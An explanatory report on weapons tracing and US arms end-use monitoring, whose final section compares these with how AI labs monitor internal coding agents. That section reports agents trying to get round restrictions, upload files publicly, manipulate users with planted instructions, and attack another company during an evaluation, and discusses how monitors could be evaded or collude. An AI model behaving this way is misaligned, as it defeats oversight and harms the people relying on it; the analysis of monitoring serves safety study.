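Tracing begins when someone recovers a diverted weapon, such as a missile falsely reported as fired. An investigator reads its markings and traces it through its maker and buyers to the point where someone diverted it. Police have long traced guns used in crimes this way. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a London organisation founded in 2011, has staff who examine weapons close to the front line. Its *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) is one of the largest wartime tracing studies and covers arms recovered from the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014.

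### From a marking to an owner

CAR's investigators work alongside the local forces that capture the weapons. They photograph each item and its markings, record by GPS where soldiers seized it, and interview the people who now hold it. They prefer to handle the weapon themselves, because pictures posted online seldom show all the marks needed for a trace, and the source of the pictures is often hard to establish.

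The most useful mark is a serial number, which identifies a single weapon. Ammunition often has only a lot number, shared by everything a factory makes from the same batch of materials. A rocket has this number on its body, but rifle cartridges normally have it only on the box. A loose cartridge may therefore show who made it and in what year, but not who bought it.

CAR next sends a trace request to the manufacturer or the exporting government, with the photographs, the markings and an account of the recovery. In WTTL's *Industry cooperation in arms supply tracing*, CAR says it gives manufacturers 28 days to answer. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of a global reporting mechanism* (2026), which plans the next three years of EU funding for CAR's tracing, leaves replies entirely to the recipient's discretion. A good reply names the buyer and includes the buyer's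 signed certificate and proof of delivery. CAR then asks the buyer what it did with the weapon, and continues down the chain until it finds the owner who lost the weapon or gave it away, or until someone doesn't reply.

A lot number can match sales to several buyers. In June 2016, Iraqi forces found a Bulgarian anti-tank rocket in an Islamic State convoy near Fallujah. Bulgaria told CAR that rockets from that lot had gone to an American company and a Serbian company. CAR could practically rule out the American company, a specialist in replica weapons, because its shipment had reached a US port only a week before the recovery. The Serbian company had bought 960 of the rockets and flown them to Burundi in April 2014, and it told the Serbian authorities that Burundi still had them. CAR asked Burundi for permission to see them but had received no reply by the time it published, so it could not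 say where the diversion had happened.

### What Islamic State was carrying

Between July 2014 and November 2017, CAR's teams spent 111 days examining 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition. The study's headline figure of more than 40,000 items is therefore nearly all ammunition, almost 93 percent of it for rifles and machine guns. Most of the ammunition was loose, so CAR could not trace it. The evidence about who supplied Islamic State comes from a much smaller set of items. By mid-November 2017, governments had sent 67 replies to CAR's requests about weapons from Iraq and Syria.

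Most of the weapons CAR saw were Soviet-type designs from China, Russia and Eastern Europe. Only 2 percent were American-made, although Islamic State showed off captured American rifles in its propaganda.

Islamic State's first big source of weapons was the Iraqi army. In 42 of the 67 replies, governments said they had originally sold the weapons to Iraq, and another 171 weapons had an Iraqi arsenal mark from before 2003. From this, Conflict Armament Research calculated that at least 12 percent of the weapons came from Iraqi stockpiles. The true share is probably much higher, since many captured weapons would have had neither an arsenal mark nor a surviving sales record.

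Foreign aid to rebels in Syria was a second source. The United States and Saudi Arabia bought Soviet-type arms from EU countries in Eastern Europe and supplied them to rebel groups, with Jordan and Turkey as intermediaries. Islamic State captured some of these arms in battle and acquired others when rebel groups merged. CAR could not rule out that people in Jordan or Turkey had also supplied Islamic State directly. Smaller quantities came from Libya and Sudan.

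In July 2014, Saudi Arabia certified that a consignment of Bulgarian rockets was for its own land forces and that it would not re-export, lend or rent them without written permission. Bulgaria shipped the rockets that December. Iraqi police recovered one from Islamic State during the battle of Ramadi, which ended in February 2016.

CAR also used lot numbers to map how Islamic State moved its supplies. It found 105 cases in which two or more pieces of ammunition shared a lot number, and drew lines between the places where soldiers had recovered them. One route ran east from Kobane in northern Syria to Mosul in Iraq. Two others followed the Tigris and the Euphrates south to Fallujah and Ramadi. Arms meant for rebels in Syria could travel these routes and be used against the Iraqi army, which the United States was supporting.

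### An anti-tank missile in 59 days

The fastest diversion in the study involved a Bulgarian anti-tank guided missile, whose launch tube Iraqi federal police recovered in Ramadi.

| Date | Event | Days since export |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2015 | The Bulgarian manufacturer exports the missile to the US Army | 0 |
| 9 February 2016 | Iraqi police recover the tube from Islamic State | 59 |
| 18 February 2016 | CAR examines it | 68 |
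| 5 May 2016 | CAR sends Bulgaria a trace request | 145 |
| 8 June 2016 | Bulgaria names the US Army as the buyer | 179 |

The manufacturer, VMZ, sold the missile through Kiesler Police Supply, an Indiana company. The export licence application included an end-user certificate, in which a buyer states who will keep the weapons, and the US Army had named the United States. Bulgarian officials told CAR in November 2016 that they had authorised exports to the United States after it agreed not to pass the arms on without Bulgaria's consent. The United States asks for a similar promise from the governments it supplies.

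Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found that the United States had not notified the supplier states before re-exporting their arms. Those states told CAR that they regarded this as diversion wherever the agreement contained a re-export clause. Some older sales had no such clause. For example, a private American company imported Romanian rockets and rifles in 2002 and 2003 under import certificates without one, so sending them on broke no promise to Romania, although some also reached Islamic State.

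Bulgaria also had a delivery certificate for the missile. Its paperwork showed a properly completed sale to the US Army and would have given an official no reason to suspect that Islamic State had obtained the missile within two months.

Bulgaria's documents show who bought the missile, and Iraqi police took it from Islamic State, but CAR had no document showing who held it in between. CAR concluded that the United States had supplied the missile to a party in the Syrian war. Its best support was a photograph, published by the rebel group Jaysh al-Nasr in December 2016, of fighters in Syria with a missile of the same type and lot. That missile's serial number was 365 and the one from Ramadi was 286, so both had probably come through the same supply chain. The photograph does not show that Jaysh al-Nasr ever had the Ramadi missile, or how Islamic State got it.

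For some Romanian rockets, there is also evidence of the middle step. In July 2016, Islamic State released a video of a crate it had captured near the Iraqi border from the New Syrian Army, a group the United States had armed and trained. The crate's lot number matched a consignment of 9,252 rockets that Romania had delivered to the US Army in December 2014. But Iraqi forces had recovered rockets from the same lot in Fallujah on 26 June, around the time of the border battle, so Islamic State had probably obtained those earlier by another route.

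The US Army could presumably explain what it did with the missile, but it had not replied to CAR when the study was published. A CAR investigator told The Defense Post that the United States has a policy of not answering weapons trace requests. The US government has nevertheless helped fund CAR, according to WTTL.

### What the sample can support

CAR could examine only what local forces had captured, kept and agreed to show it. In Syria, its teams worked only in the Kurdish-held north-east, and only until September 2015. CAR suggests that it saw so few American rifles partly because soldiers may have taken the best weapons for themselves before its teams arrived. A single cache near Mosul contained 183 Chinese machine guns, a tenth of all the weapons in the study. If Iraqi soldiers had missed that cache, the figures for machine guns and for Chinese weapons would be noticeably different.

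CAR also chose which items to trace, usually those that mattered most to its investigations, partly to avoid overloading the governments whose help it needed. The 42 Iraqi sales among 67 replies therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of Islamic State's whole arsenal that came from such sales.

According to *A Case For Tracing*, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent 3,087 trace requests worldwide from 2015 to 2019 and received 1,238 responses, a rate of 40 percent, and some of those responses did not help. In 30 percent of attempted traces, CAR could not get the records because someone had discarded them, they had reportedly "expired", or the company or state that held them no longer existed. Of the 2,578 recovered weapons that CAR could date, 71 percent were more than 20 years old, which is how long an international agreement asks states to keep export records.

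These gaps are also uneven. Seven European states answered more than 95 percent of CAR's requests, while others rarely replied. CAR learned of the American and Saudi purchases because Bulgaria and Romania shared their records. Russia and China together made more than half of the arms in the Islamic State study, but Russia had not answered requests about a brand of cartridge that CAR kept finding. If a buyer of Russian arms had broken the same kind of promise, CAR might never have been able to show it. The study is therefore likely to overstate the role of governments that buy from cooperative exporters.

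Secrecy makes other supply routes hard to trace. The United States has acknowledged supporting Syrian rebels, but a covert supply programme leaves no public register of weapons for investigators to check. Some suppliers also remove the evidence. Someone had ground the markings off several Bulgarian rockets, and CAR found others repacked in plain plastic bags. Occasionally the method of concealment is a clue to the source. Someone had milled the serial numbers off two Chinese rifles from Kobane and painted the bare metal black, exactly as on hundreds of rifles that Sudan's intelligence service had supplied to armed groups in South Sudan.

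Despite these problems, the individual traces are strong evidence. A serial number matched to an export licence shows who bought that weapon, and finds from several separate deliveries show that American and Saudi purchases reached Islamic State repeatedly. The sample cannot establish the broader conclusion of Conflict Armament Research (CAR) that foreign supplies gave the group far more weapons than it could have captured on the battlefield, because CAR did not know how many weapons came from either source. The conclusion is most plausible for anti-tank rockets. Nearly 40 percent of the main types that CAR found in Iraq dated from 2014 or later, and Islamic State made its biggest captures from the Iraqi army in mid-2014. However, some of the newer rockets may have come from fresh supplies to Iraqi and Syrian government forces.

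### Bulgarian mortar rounds in Darfur

A more recent case began in November 2024, when pro-government fighters in Sudan seized a supply convoy in North Darfur and posted photographs and videos of its cargo online. The convoy was carrying arms to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary force at war with Sudan's army, in a region under a UN arms embargo. Two months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Fanning Flames* (2024) had listed alleged support for the RSF from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as a possible violation of that embargo.

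Some 81mm mortar rounds had a visible number on them. On 19 December, Bulgaria told UN investigators that it had shipped rounds with the same number to the UAE's military in 2019, according to a letter described in TimesLIVE's *UN panel investigates UAE links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025). The trace took only weeks. The article calls the number a serial number, but many rounds shared it, so it can identify only a batch.

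Bulgaria also said it had not authorised any re-export to Sudan. According to AFP's *UAE says foils bid to transfer weapons to Sudan army*, the Bulgarian manufacturer, Dunarit, said the UAE's defence ministry had "fully received" the products, and published a certificate from August 2020 for a UAE military order of 15,000 rounds. If Dunarit is right, nobody diverted the rounds on their way to the UAE. But the certificate is later than the shipment Bulgaria described, so it may relate to a different delivery.

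An Emirati official told Politico that the UAE "categorically rejects any claims of providing support to the RSF", according to Novinite's *Sudan Warns EU*. This general denial does not explain how rounds sold to the UAE's military reached Darfur. The number on the rounds does not show how they got there either, because it would be the same whether they were stolen from an Emirati depot or shipped by the Emirati government.

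Other finds make theft a less likely explanation because they include howitzers and armoured vehicles, which are much harder to steal than a few crates of mortar rounds. Amnesty International's *Advanced Chinese Weaponry Provided by UAE Identified in Breach of Arms Embargo* (2025) used images from Sudan to identify Chinese guided bombs and howitzers, and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly supplied them. Amnesty has also reported French defensive systems on Emirati-supplied armoured vehicles in RSF hands.

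The French company Lacroix confirmed that it had sold the defensive systems to the Emirati armed forces, under export licences with certificates barring re-export. It did not say whether the UAE had asked permission to send them to Sudan. KNDS France replied that it had sold only to Lacroix, within France, and did not know the end user. Both replies are in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sudan*.

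These companies and governments were defending past sales. The next sale is a separate decision, and Sudan has urged the EU to stop supplying the UAE. EU rules already require member states to consider a buyer's record on re-exports before they license more arms. Bulgaria's foreign ministry did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

### Why the answer comes late

An official who inspects a recipient's depot can find that a missile is missing, while tracing can show who ended up with it and, if enough people answer the investigators' questions, who lost it or passed it on. Tracing also requires no right of inspection, so CAR did not need to visit American depots to show that the US Army had passed on Bulgarian missiles.

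A trace cannot start until someone has recovered the weapon, and by then whoever had it may have used it. A developer who reviews an AI agent's old logs already has them, whereas CAR has to wait for a battle and then for permission to see what the winners found. Tracing also takes time. After the missile was recovered in Ramadi, it took 120 days to learn who had bought it, twice as long as the missile had taken to reach Islamic State. Bulgaria was responsible for only 34 of those days, while 77 passed between CAR's examination of the tube and its letter to Bulgaria.

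The Council of the European Union therefore overstates CAR's speed when it describes the method as "proven to detect diversion almost immediately". It adds that in some cases CAR's teams have discovered unauthorised transfers within two months of a weapon leaving the factory. If that refers to the Ramadi missile, the missile was diverted in less than two months, but CAR first saw the tube on day 68 and did not have the buyer confirmed until day 179.

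A late reply to a trace request can still prevent the next diversion if the exporter acts on it. On 27 January 2016, Romania confirmed to CAR that a machine gun recovered from Islamic State in 2014 had come from a sale to the US Army. Six weeks later, a Romanian company delivered 7,356 rockets to the same buyer, under a certificate from January 2015. In September 2017, CAR found a rocket from that consignment in a hospital compound in Mosul, where Islamic State had modified it to fit a home-made launcher. Before the rockets left Romania, the country knew that at least one weapon had gone from the US Army to Islamic State, though one machine gun may have seemed too little reason to delay an order already in progress.

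Checks after delivery could shorten the wait. Under the 2026 plan, EU member states can ask CAR to visit a buyer and verify that it still has the arms. Such a visit to Burundi could have shown whether the 960 rockets were still there, if the government had let the inspectors in.

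## What US arms checks find worldwide, and what follows

The Jeeps in Guatemala and the missiles in Ukraine were unusual cases, so they cannot show how often American checks find problems elsewhere or what usually happens afterwards. A wider view comes from DSCA's tracker of suspected violations involving arms transferred between governments, and from the State Department's annual reports on Blue Lantern, its checks on commercial sales.

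### How incidents reach the tracker

In February 2025, the tracker listed 158 incidents, most of which officials had reported to the State Department between 2019 and 2024. GAO analysed the tracker for an audit published that September and gave counts for some of the ways the incidents came to light. Recipients reported 15 themselves, including losses and storage problems; news outlets or social media revealed 12; DSCA's visiting teams found four; and two came through intelligence channels. GAO gives no such count for the other 125.

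State Department officials said they learn of potential violations mainly through monitoring by embassy staff, so this monitoring probably accounts for most of the rest. If so, the tracker, like Golden Sentry, is biased towards recording missing items and poor storage rather than misuse.

The United States has supplied arms to more than 100 governments, so 158 incidents in about six years averages roughly one per recipient every four years. That fits the Pentagon's view that real concerns are rare. But the count also depends on what embassy staff decide to report.

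The Pentagon's manual tells embassy staff to report every potential violation immediately. State Department officials told GAO that they do not expect to hear about every infraction, but they have never written down which ones staff should report. One official thought staff should report any breach of the storage rules for sensitive weapons, while another thought they could deal with a problem such as a hole in a fence on their own. Embassy staff in four countries said that if they found a storeroom door without the required lock, they might work with the recipient to fix it before reporting anything. According to a Pentagon official, staff might also not report unsecured night vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host government.

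Getting a missing lock replaced is a sensible first step, but if staff do this at five depots in a row without reporting it, nobody in Washington can see that the recipient has a general problem with storage. An office that reports every missing lock will also make its host country look worse than an office that has them replaced without reporting them, so comparing countries by their number of reported incidents would be a mistake.

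Some reports reach the State Department late. In 17 cases, it heard about an incident more than a month after DSCA did. In one case, it learned of an incident more than a year after someone first identified it, because DSCA, the regional military command and the embassy spent so long gathering facts. GAO also found three incidents missing from the tracker that other sources had reported directly to the State Department, whose staff cannot add incidents to it.

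### Closed cases without findings

The State Department can update the tracker with the progress and results of its investigations, but GAO's figures for February 2025 show that it often doesn't.

| | Open | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some information on status or findings | 20 | 62 | 82 |
| No information on status or findings | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 105 | 158 |

Even among the 62 closed cases with some information, 30 had no clear finding on questions such as whether the recipient had committed a violation. That leaves 32 cases with a clear finding, a fifth of the total. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had been with the State Department for more than three years.

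A case can be marked closed without an investigation. In 2022, the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, which an investigator would need to begin tracing it. The entry was marked closed in 2024, but the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated the incident. Another official did not remember a February 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had acquired an American military vehicle. When GAO interviewed him in March 2025, he said he would need more information to decide whether to look into it.

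The department has done better than this at least once. After a report in January 2023 that a recipient had moved military vehicles between units, officials questioned the embassy, read the transfer agreements and consulted the department's lawyers. By March they had decided that the move was not a violation but that the recipient should correct it. Two years later, they were still working with the recipient on the correction.

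This treatment is uneven partly because the department has no required steps or deadlines for these investigations. As of September 2025, its Foreign Affairs Manual did not specify which office should carry them out. The office that has done so since about 2019 keeps no official records of most of its findings, and its staff had to search their old emails to answer GAO's questions.

Congress hears about very few of the incidents. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the State Department reported three violations to Congress and judged all three non-substantial. One was a failure to secure American equipment, which officials described in an informal briefing. The other two, which the department reported formally, were in a single country where a hostile armed group was operating American-supplied vehicles. The second formal report took 30 weeks, although the law requires immediate reporting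 of unauthorised transfers.

The department did not necessarily break the law by leaving out the other incidents, since it has no duty to tell Congress about a missing lock, for example. But it could not show that it had considered whether most of these incidents met the legal criteria, or confirm that it had reported five apparently unauthorised transfers listed in the tracker. Officials also told GAO that they usually wait to confirm a violation before they consider telling Congress, although the law does not require confirmation for substantial violations. Congress can therefore go uninformed for years while a case stays open.

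### New sales during open investigations

GAO chose 12 incidents, involving 12 recipients, to examine more closely. While those incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those recipients.

The governments that bought the $46 billion of arms were under investigation, but they may not have broken their agreements. The law bars sales only after a formal determination of a substantial violation. In one of the 12 cases, DSCA suspected that a recipient was using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but the State Department decided that this was not a violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. GAO selected the incidents for their variety, so they cannot be used to estimate how often open investigations and new sales overlap worldwide.

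More worryingly, the State Department could not produce any record of findings or actions for 10 of the 12 incidents. In a separate case, the department had not finished investigating whether a recipient had tampered with an American weapon in November 2023. By February 2025, the government was considering giving that recipient more weapons of a similar kind. If it goes ahead before the investigation ends, the result will come too late to affect the decision.

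A confirmed violation can have consequences. In one case outside the 12, the department determined that a recipient had made an unauthorised transfer. It paused security assistance to that country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. In another such case, it confirmed that a recipient had moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved, and wrote to the recipient about it.

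These two cases appear to be among the three the department reported to Congress, since it had written determinations for only three incidents. If so, the department paused the aid over a violation it considered non-substantial. The law did not require a pause, so officials can evidently choose a response between a warning letter and a complete ban on sales.

The US seems to restrict arms sales very rarely because of misuse. In 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked which investigations had led to a pause, reduction or cancellation of arms sales since 2012. The Department of Defense answered in *DoD Responses to Inquiries on GAO Report Regarding Civilian Harm in Yemen* that the State Department had not told it to pause, reduce or cancel any government-to-government sale or delivery after investigating reports of misuse. The Biden administration had paused two sales of precision-guided munitions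 to Saudi Arabia because of concern about civilian casualties in Yemen, but the Pentagon did not count this as the result of such an investigation.

A decade without a penalty shows little about how much misuse there was. The State Department told Warren in a separate letter that it generally cannot resolve allegations of war crimes conclusively because it does not receive enough information. The Pentagon said it had no plans to extend Golden Sentry to how recipients use arms in their operations, partly because its people cannot safely enter combat zones.

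### Blue Lantern before and after shipment

For commercial sales, the State Department both issues the export licence and runs the checks. This makes a warning more likely to reach the people making the decision than in Golden Sentry, where it has to pass between two departments.

According to GAO's *Export Controls*, an audit from February 2023, officials check before licensing that the buyer is genuine and ordered the goods. After shipment, they check that the buyer received the goods and is using them as the licence allows. Checks between licensing and shipment are relatively rare. Embassy staff usually write to the foreign government or company, and the department recommends that they also visit, especially if the buyer is new.

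If a buyer fails a check before licensing, the department can refuse the licence or attach conditions, and the arms may never leave the United States. If a buyer fails a check after shipment, the department can suspend or revoke the licence and add the buyer to its watch list, but the buyer may already have the arms. The yearly share of unfavourable results includes both risky exports that officials stopped in time and problems they found only after shipment.

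The figures below all originate in the department's annual reports. Those for fiscal year 2010 come from WTTL's *State's End-Use Checks Produce More "Unfavorable" Results* (2012), those for 2021 from GAO, and those for 2022 from *Defense Export Checks Find Rate of Problems Holding Steady* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm also summarised the results for 2024 and 2025.

| Fiscal year | Checks closed | Unfavourable share |
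|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 723 | 21% |
| 2021 | 256 | 30% |
| 2022 | 226 | 30% |
| 2024 | 341 | 36% |
| 2025 | More than 350 | 27% |

The 2010 figure is not directly comparable with the others. Until 2019, the department counted every licence application that a check might indirectly affect. It now counts only applications that bear directly on the check, partly because including irrelevant favourable cases could give false assurance. Some of the increase since 2010 may therefore come from the change in counting.

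An unfavourable result means the facts did not match the licence application or approval, or officials could not get satisfactory answers. In fiscal year 2025, the leading cause was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. Some of those companies may have had something to hide, while others may have ignored a letter from an embassy. The department has good reason to hesitate over a licence in either case, but ignoring a letter is much weaker evidence of diversion than hiding something.

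Only a few of the unfavourable cases involved unauthorised re-exports or re-transfers. There were four in 2021, three in 2022 and four in 2024, or between 1 and 2 percent of the checks closed in each year. The department nevertheless reported no indications of potential or actual diversion in 2022, so it must have been defining diversion more narrowly than usual.

The consequences are usually administrative. Officials return or deny applications, remove parties from licences and update the watch list. In 2022, officials referred seven of the 67 unfavourable checks to the department's compliance office, according to WTTL's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, they suspended routine checks there and relied on the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions. They resumed limited site visits the following fiscal year.

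### Why the unfavourable share is not a diversion rate

In fiscal year 2021, the department began checks on 281 of 19,125 authorisations and requests, or about 1.5 percent. Picking cases by risk makes sense if the aim is to catch problems with a small staff, but the results are weak evidence about the exports that nobody checked.

Suppose the department issues 20,000 authorisations, checks the 300 that look most suspicious and finds problems with 90 of them. It would report an unfavourable share of 30 percent, however many of the other 19,700 also have problems. If 1 percent of those do, about 1.4 percent of all authorisations have problems, and if 10 percent do, the overall figure is about 10.3 percent.

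Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret for the same reason. The unfavourable share fell from 36 percent in 2024 to 27 percent in 2025, while the number of checks begun rose from 292 to more than 390. Buyers may have become more reliable, or the department may have used the extra checks on less suspicious cases, which would lower the share even if buyers behaved the same.

The regional figures vary even more. In South and Central Asia, the unfavourable share rose from about 17 percent to 50 percent in a year, but the department had begun only about six checks there in 2024, so one or two cases could change the percentage a lot. Europe had far more checks, and the fall in its share from 41 percent to 22 percent is too large to attribute to small numbers. But the figures don't show whether European buyers improved or the department chose different ones to check.

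A random sample would help show how common problems are. If the department checked 300 randomly chosen authorisations and found problems with three, it could estimate that between about 0.2 and 3 percent of all authorisations had problems of the kind that its checks can detect. But this would nearly double the number of checks in a typical year, and most of the extra ones would find nothing. Embassies with few staff might reasonably prefer to follow up warning signs, though this leaves the overall rate unknown.

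### American armoured vehicles in Yemen

In February 2019, CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had passed American-made weapons and vehicles to militias in Yemen, including fighters linked to al-Qaeda. The two countries were leading a coalition against the Houthi rebels. They had promised not to transfer the equipment without American permission, and the Pentagon said it had given none. The coalition denied the allegations a few days later, as CNN reported in *Saudi-led coalition denies supplying Houthis, al Qaeda-linked fighters with US weapons* (2019).

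The clearest allegation against the UAE concerned MRAPs, heavily armoured vehicles designed to survive mines and ambushes. CNN had found them with the Giants Brigades, an ultra-conservative Yemeni militia. An Emirati official did not dispute that the militia had the vehicles, but argued that it was part of the Yemeni forces and under the UAE's direct supervision, so the vehicles were still in the coalition's "collective possession".

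The State Department and the Pentagon opened a joint investigation, and the United States paused further deliveries to the UAE. CNN's *The US cleared the way for a new arms sale*, published in May 2020, describes what followed. American officials visited the UAE in September 2019 to find out what had happened to the vehicles. In October, while the investigation was still under way, CNN reported that militias in Yemen had again received MRAPs. By then, the Giants Brigades had joined the separatists and were fighting government forces that Saudi Arabia had armed with American weapons. In November, CNN obtained a letter in which the State Department blamed the delay on "continued insufficient responses" from both allies.

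The investigation took more than a year and ended in early 2020. Government officials told CNN that it had cleared the UAE. According to another source, the State Department told some leaders in Congress that it was "satisfied no actual transfers were made". The department did not publish the findings and said publicly only that the UAE now had a better understanding of its obligations.

On 7 May 2020, DSCA announced approval of a possible sale of up to 4,569 surplus MRAPs to the UAE for an estimated $556 million. Janes' *US approves more surplus MRAPs for UAE* notes that this was the second approval for that number of vehicles in six years. The sale was the next phase of a 2014 deal that the United States had put on hold for the investigation. That delay was therefore the UAE's only known penalty for allegedly passing on vehicles of the same type.

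"No actual transfers" is hard to reconcile with the Emirati official's explanation unless the department accepted that lending vehicles to a supervised militia is not a transfer. But under the sales agreements, both governments were supposed to keep control of the vehicles, and CNN had reported a militia using them in a separatist campaign. An aide to the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee still described the inquiry as one into "the unauthorized re-transfer of MRAPs". Without the department's reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether it found CNN's evidence wrong or interpreted the rules generously.

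The outcome also gives the next official little information to use. One senior American official told CNN that the Emiratis did not think they had done anything wrong, which "doesn't really bode well for future compliance". The arms later found in Darfur, which the UAE denies supplying, add to that concern. The investigation would not have covered those arms because they were not American, but a published finding on Yemen could have helped other governments considering sales to the UAE.

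### The case for leniency

One reasonable argument for treating violations gently is that monitoring depends on the recipient's cooperation. American inspectors can enter a foreign depot only if the recipient lets them, and recipients themselves reported 15 of the incidents in the tracker. If a government lost its next delivery every time it admitted a violation, governments would probably admit much less. A complete break with the recipient would harm monitoring even more, because the recipient would keep the arms it already had and inspectors might no longer be able to see them.

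Alliances also affect how the US responds. A senior official who defended the MRAP sale told CNN that the UAE was a key ally and that the sale was in the American national interest. The law allows for such cases by letting the President certify, even after a substantial violation, that ending a country's eligibility would significantly harm American security. Cash sales and deliveries from earlier sales can then continue unless Congress passes a joint resolution against the recipient.

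These arguments support mild penalties but do not justify leaving cases without a finding. Officials told GAO that they might consider the effect on foreign relations when deciding whether a violation is substantial. This makes it easy to mistake a diplomatic judgement for a factual one. The department could instead record that a recipient had broken its agreement and that the United States had decided to keep supplying it for other reasons. The sale would still go ahead, and officials considering the next one would know about the violation.

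Leniency also weakens the incentive the Pentagon relies on, because a government that keeps buying arms during years of open investigations has little reason to fear losing the next purchase. The pause in aid after the confirmed transfer violation was probably more persuasive, and it did not require a permanent break.

In 2025, GAO recommended that the State Department define which incidents embassies should report, set deadlines for investigations, make an office responsible for them, record the results, share them with other officials and establish procedures for deciding what to tell Congress. The department agreed to all six recommendations, none of which would require it to punish a recipient or stop a sale.

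## How AI laboratories watch agents used inside the company

American embassy staff must observe a supplied item or group of items once a quarter. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has an AI model review almost everything its internal coding agents do. This is possible because the agents work on OpenAI's own systems and produce logs, so monitoring them requires no site visits or permission from a host government. Developers have a particular reason to watch these agents because staff use them to train new models and research AI safety. A misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could sabotage work that might reveal its faults.

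### OpenAI's monitor of coding agents

In March 2026, an OpenAI researcher announced in *How we monitor internal coding agents* that the company was monitoring 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It read the agent's whole trajectory, including what the agent saw, its tool use, and its chain of thought.

The monitor reviews an agent's actions after they happen. It grades what it finds by severity, and the more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. This is much faster than arms monitoring, where a loss report from Ukraine could take eight months to arrive, but it is still too slow to stop an agent from sending a file out of the company.

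OpenAI reported that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in about five months. It raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by employees testing the system, and none at the highest level. That is at most about one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories, if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. The misconduct it found included attempts to get round restrictions, to upload files to the public internet and to manipulate users with planted instructions. OpenAI had not detected any real cases of sabotage or scheming.

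Some of these cases were hard to interpret. After receiving the question "What is the time" hundreds of times, one model began writing messages that told the user to delete login keys without asking. OpenAI thought this looked more like "extreme confusion" than a serious attempt at manipulation. A reader of the post thought the model was trying to make the messages stop. The log of what the model wrote isn't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

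The 0.1 percent missing from the 99.9 percent figure came mainly from bespoke or local setups, which OpenAI said it was working to include. Out of 20 million trajectories, 0.1 percent would be about 20,000, many times the number of moderate alerts. Employees who run agents on these setups may well be using them for unusual tasks.

A bigger problem is that the figure covers only internal coding. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. A few weeks before the paper was published, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, which was not ordinary coding work.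 The embassy office in El Salvador similarly inspected everything on its list, but the list omitted most of the equipment.

After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. In the new system, detectors first examine the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the runs it monitors.

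OpenAI's system now pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. American arms sales, by contrast, can continue while a case is still open. A pause of a few hours is much less disruptive than suspending an arms deal, which makes a strict rule easier for OpenAI to adopt.

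### Why matching employees' reports proves little

As evidence that its monitor works, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything that employees independently reported, as well as misconduct they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, because a monitor that missed what staff could see would be nearly useless. But it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how much misconduct both the employees and the monitor missed.

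Suppose agents misbehave 200 times, 20 of them blatantly and 180 subtly. Employees notice and report 10 of the blatant cases. The monitor flags all 20 blatant cases and 18 of the subtle ones. It has caught everything the employees reported, and nearly four times as many cases overall, but its detection rate is only 19 percent.

The comparison is less informative because employees almost certainly don't come across misconduct at random. They see what breaks their work or looks odd on the screen, much as the press in Guatemala noticed the armed Jeeps. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes the same objection, that the match "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases". Even if employees did find misconduct at random, a perfect score on ten reports would be compatible with a true detection rate as low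 as about 74 percent.

A reader of the March post asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against agents trying to evade it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack. OpenAI expected its monitors to detect the planning in the chain of thought, which its models then seemed unable to control. The researcher also said that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was now a high priority. Relying on the chain of thought is reasonable for a model that plans in readable text, but it becomes less effective as models learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of that text.

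A developer can measure detection more directly with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts in which it has deliberately planted misconduct. Since it knows how many it planted, it can count how many the monitor finds. GovAI wants companies to publish how many of these transcripts reach a human reviewer, how many the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. It also wants them to report coverage separately for each type of use, which would have exposed the limits of the 99.9 percent figure much sooner. The synthetic attack results are only useful if the planted attacks resemble what a misaligned agent would do, which nobody can fully check in advance.

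### Monitors from the same family as the agent

Another reader of OpenAI's post asked why a scheming model would report a copy of itself. A monitor might side with the agent and deliberately stay silent. Even an honest monitor might have the same faults as the agent and so accept the same workarounds.

The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but thought it made sense to rely mainly on the company's most powerful models for now. In practice, several monitors, including older models, review every trajectory. The researcher also said that most of the misconduct OpenAI sees comes from an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to. That is a fair answer to the first worry, because a monitor has no obvious stake in whether another agent finishes its task, but it does less to address the second.

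A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches misconduct the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 20 percent of misconduct and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent. If they miss the same cases, the figure stays at 20 percent. Models from the same company probably share much of their training, so the true figure is likely somewhere in between.

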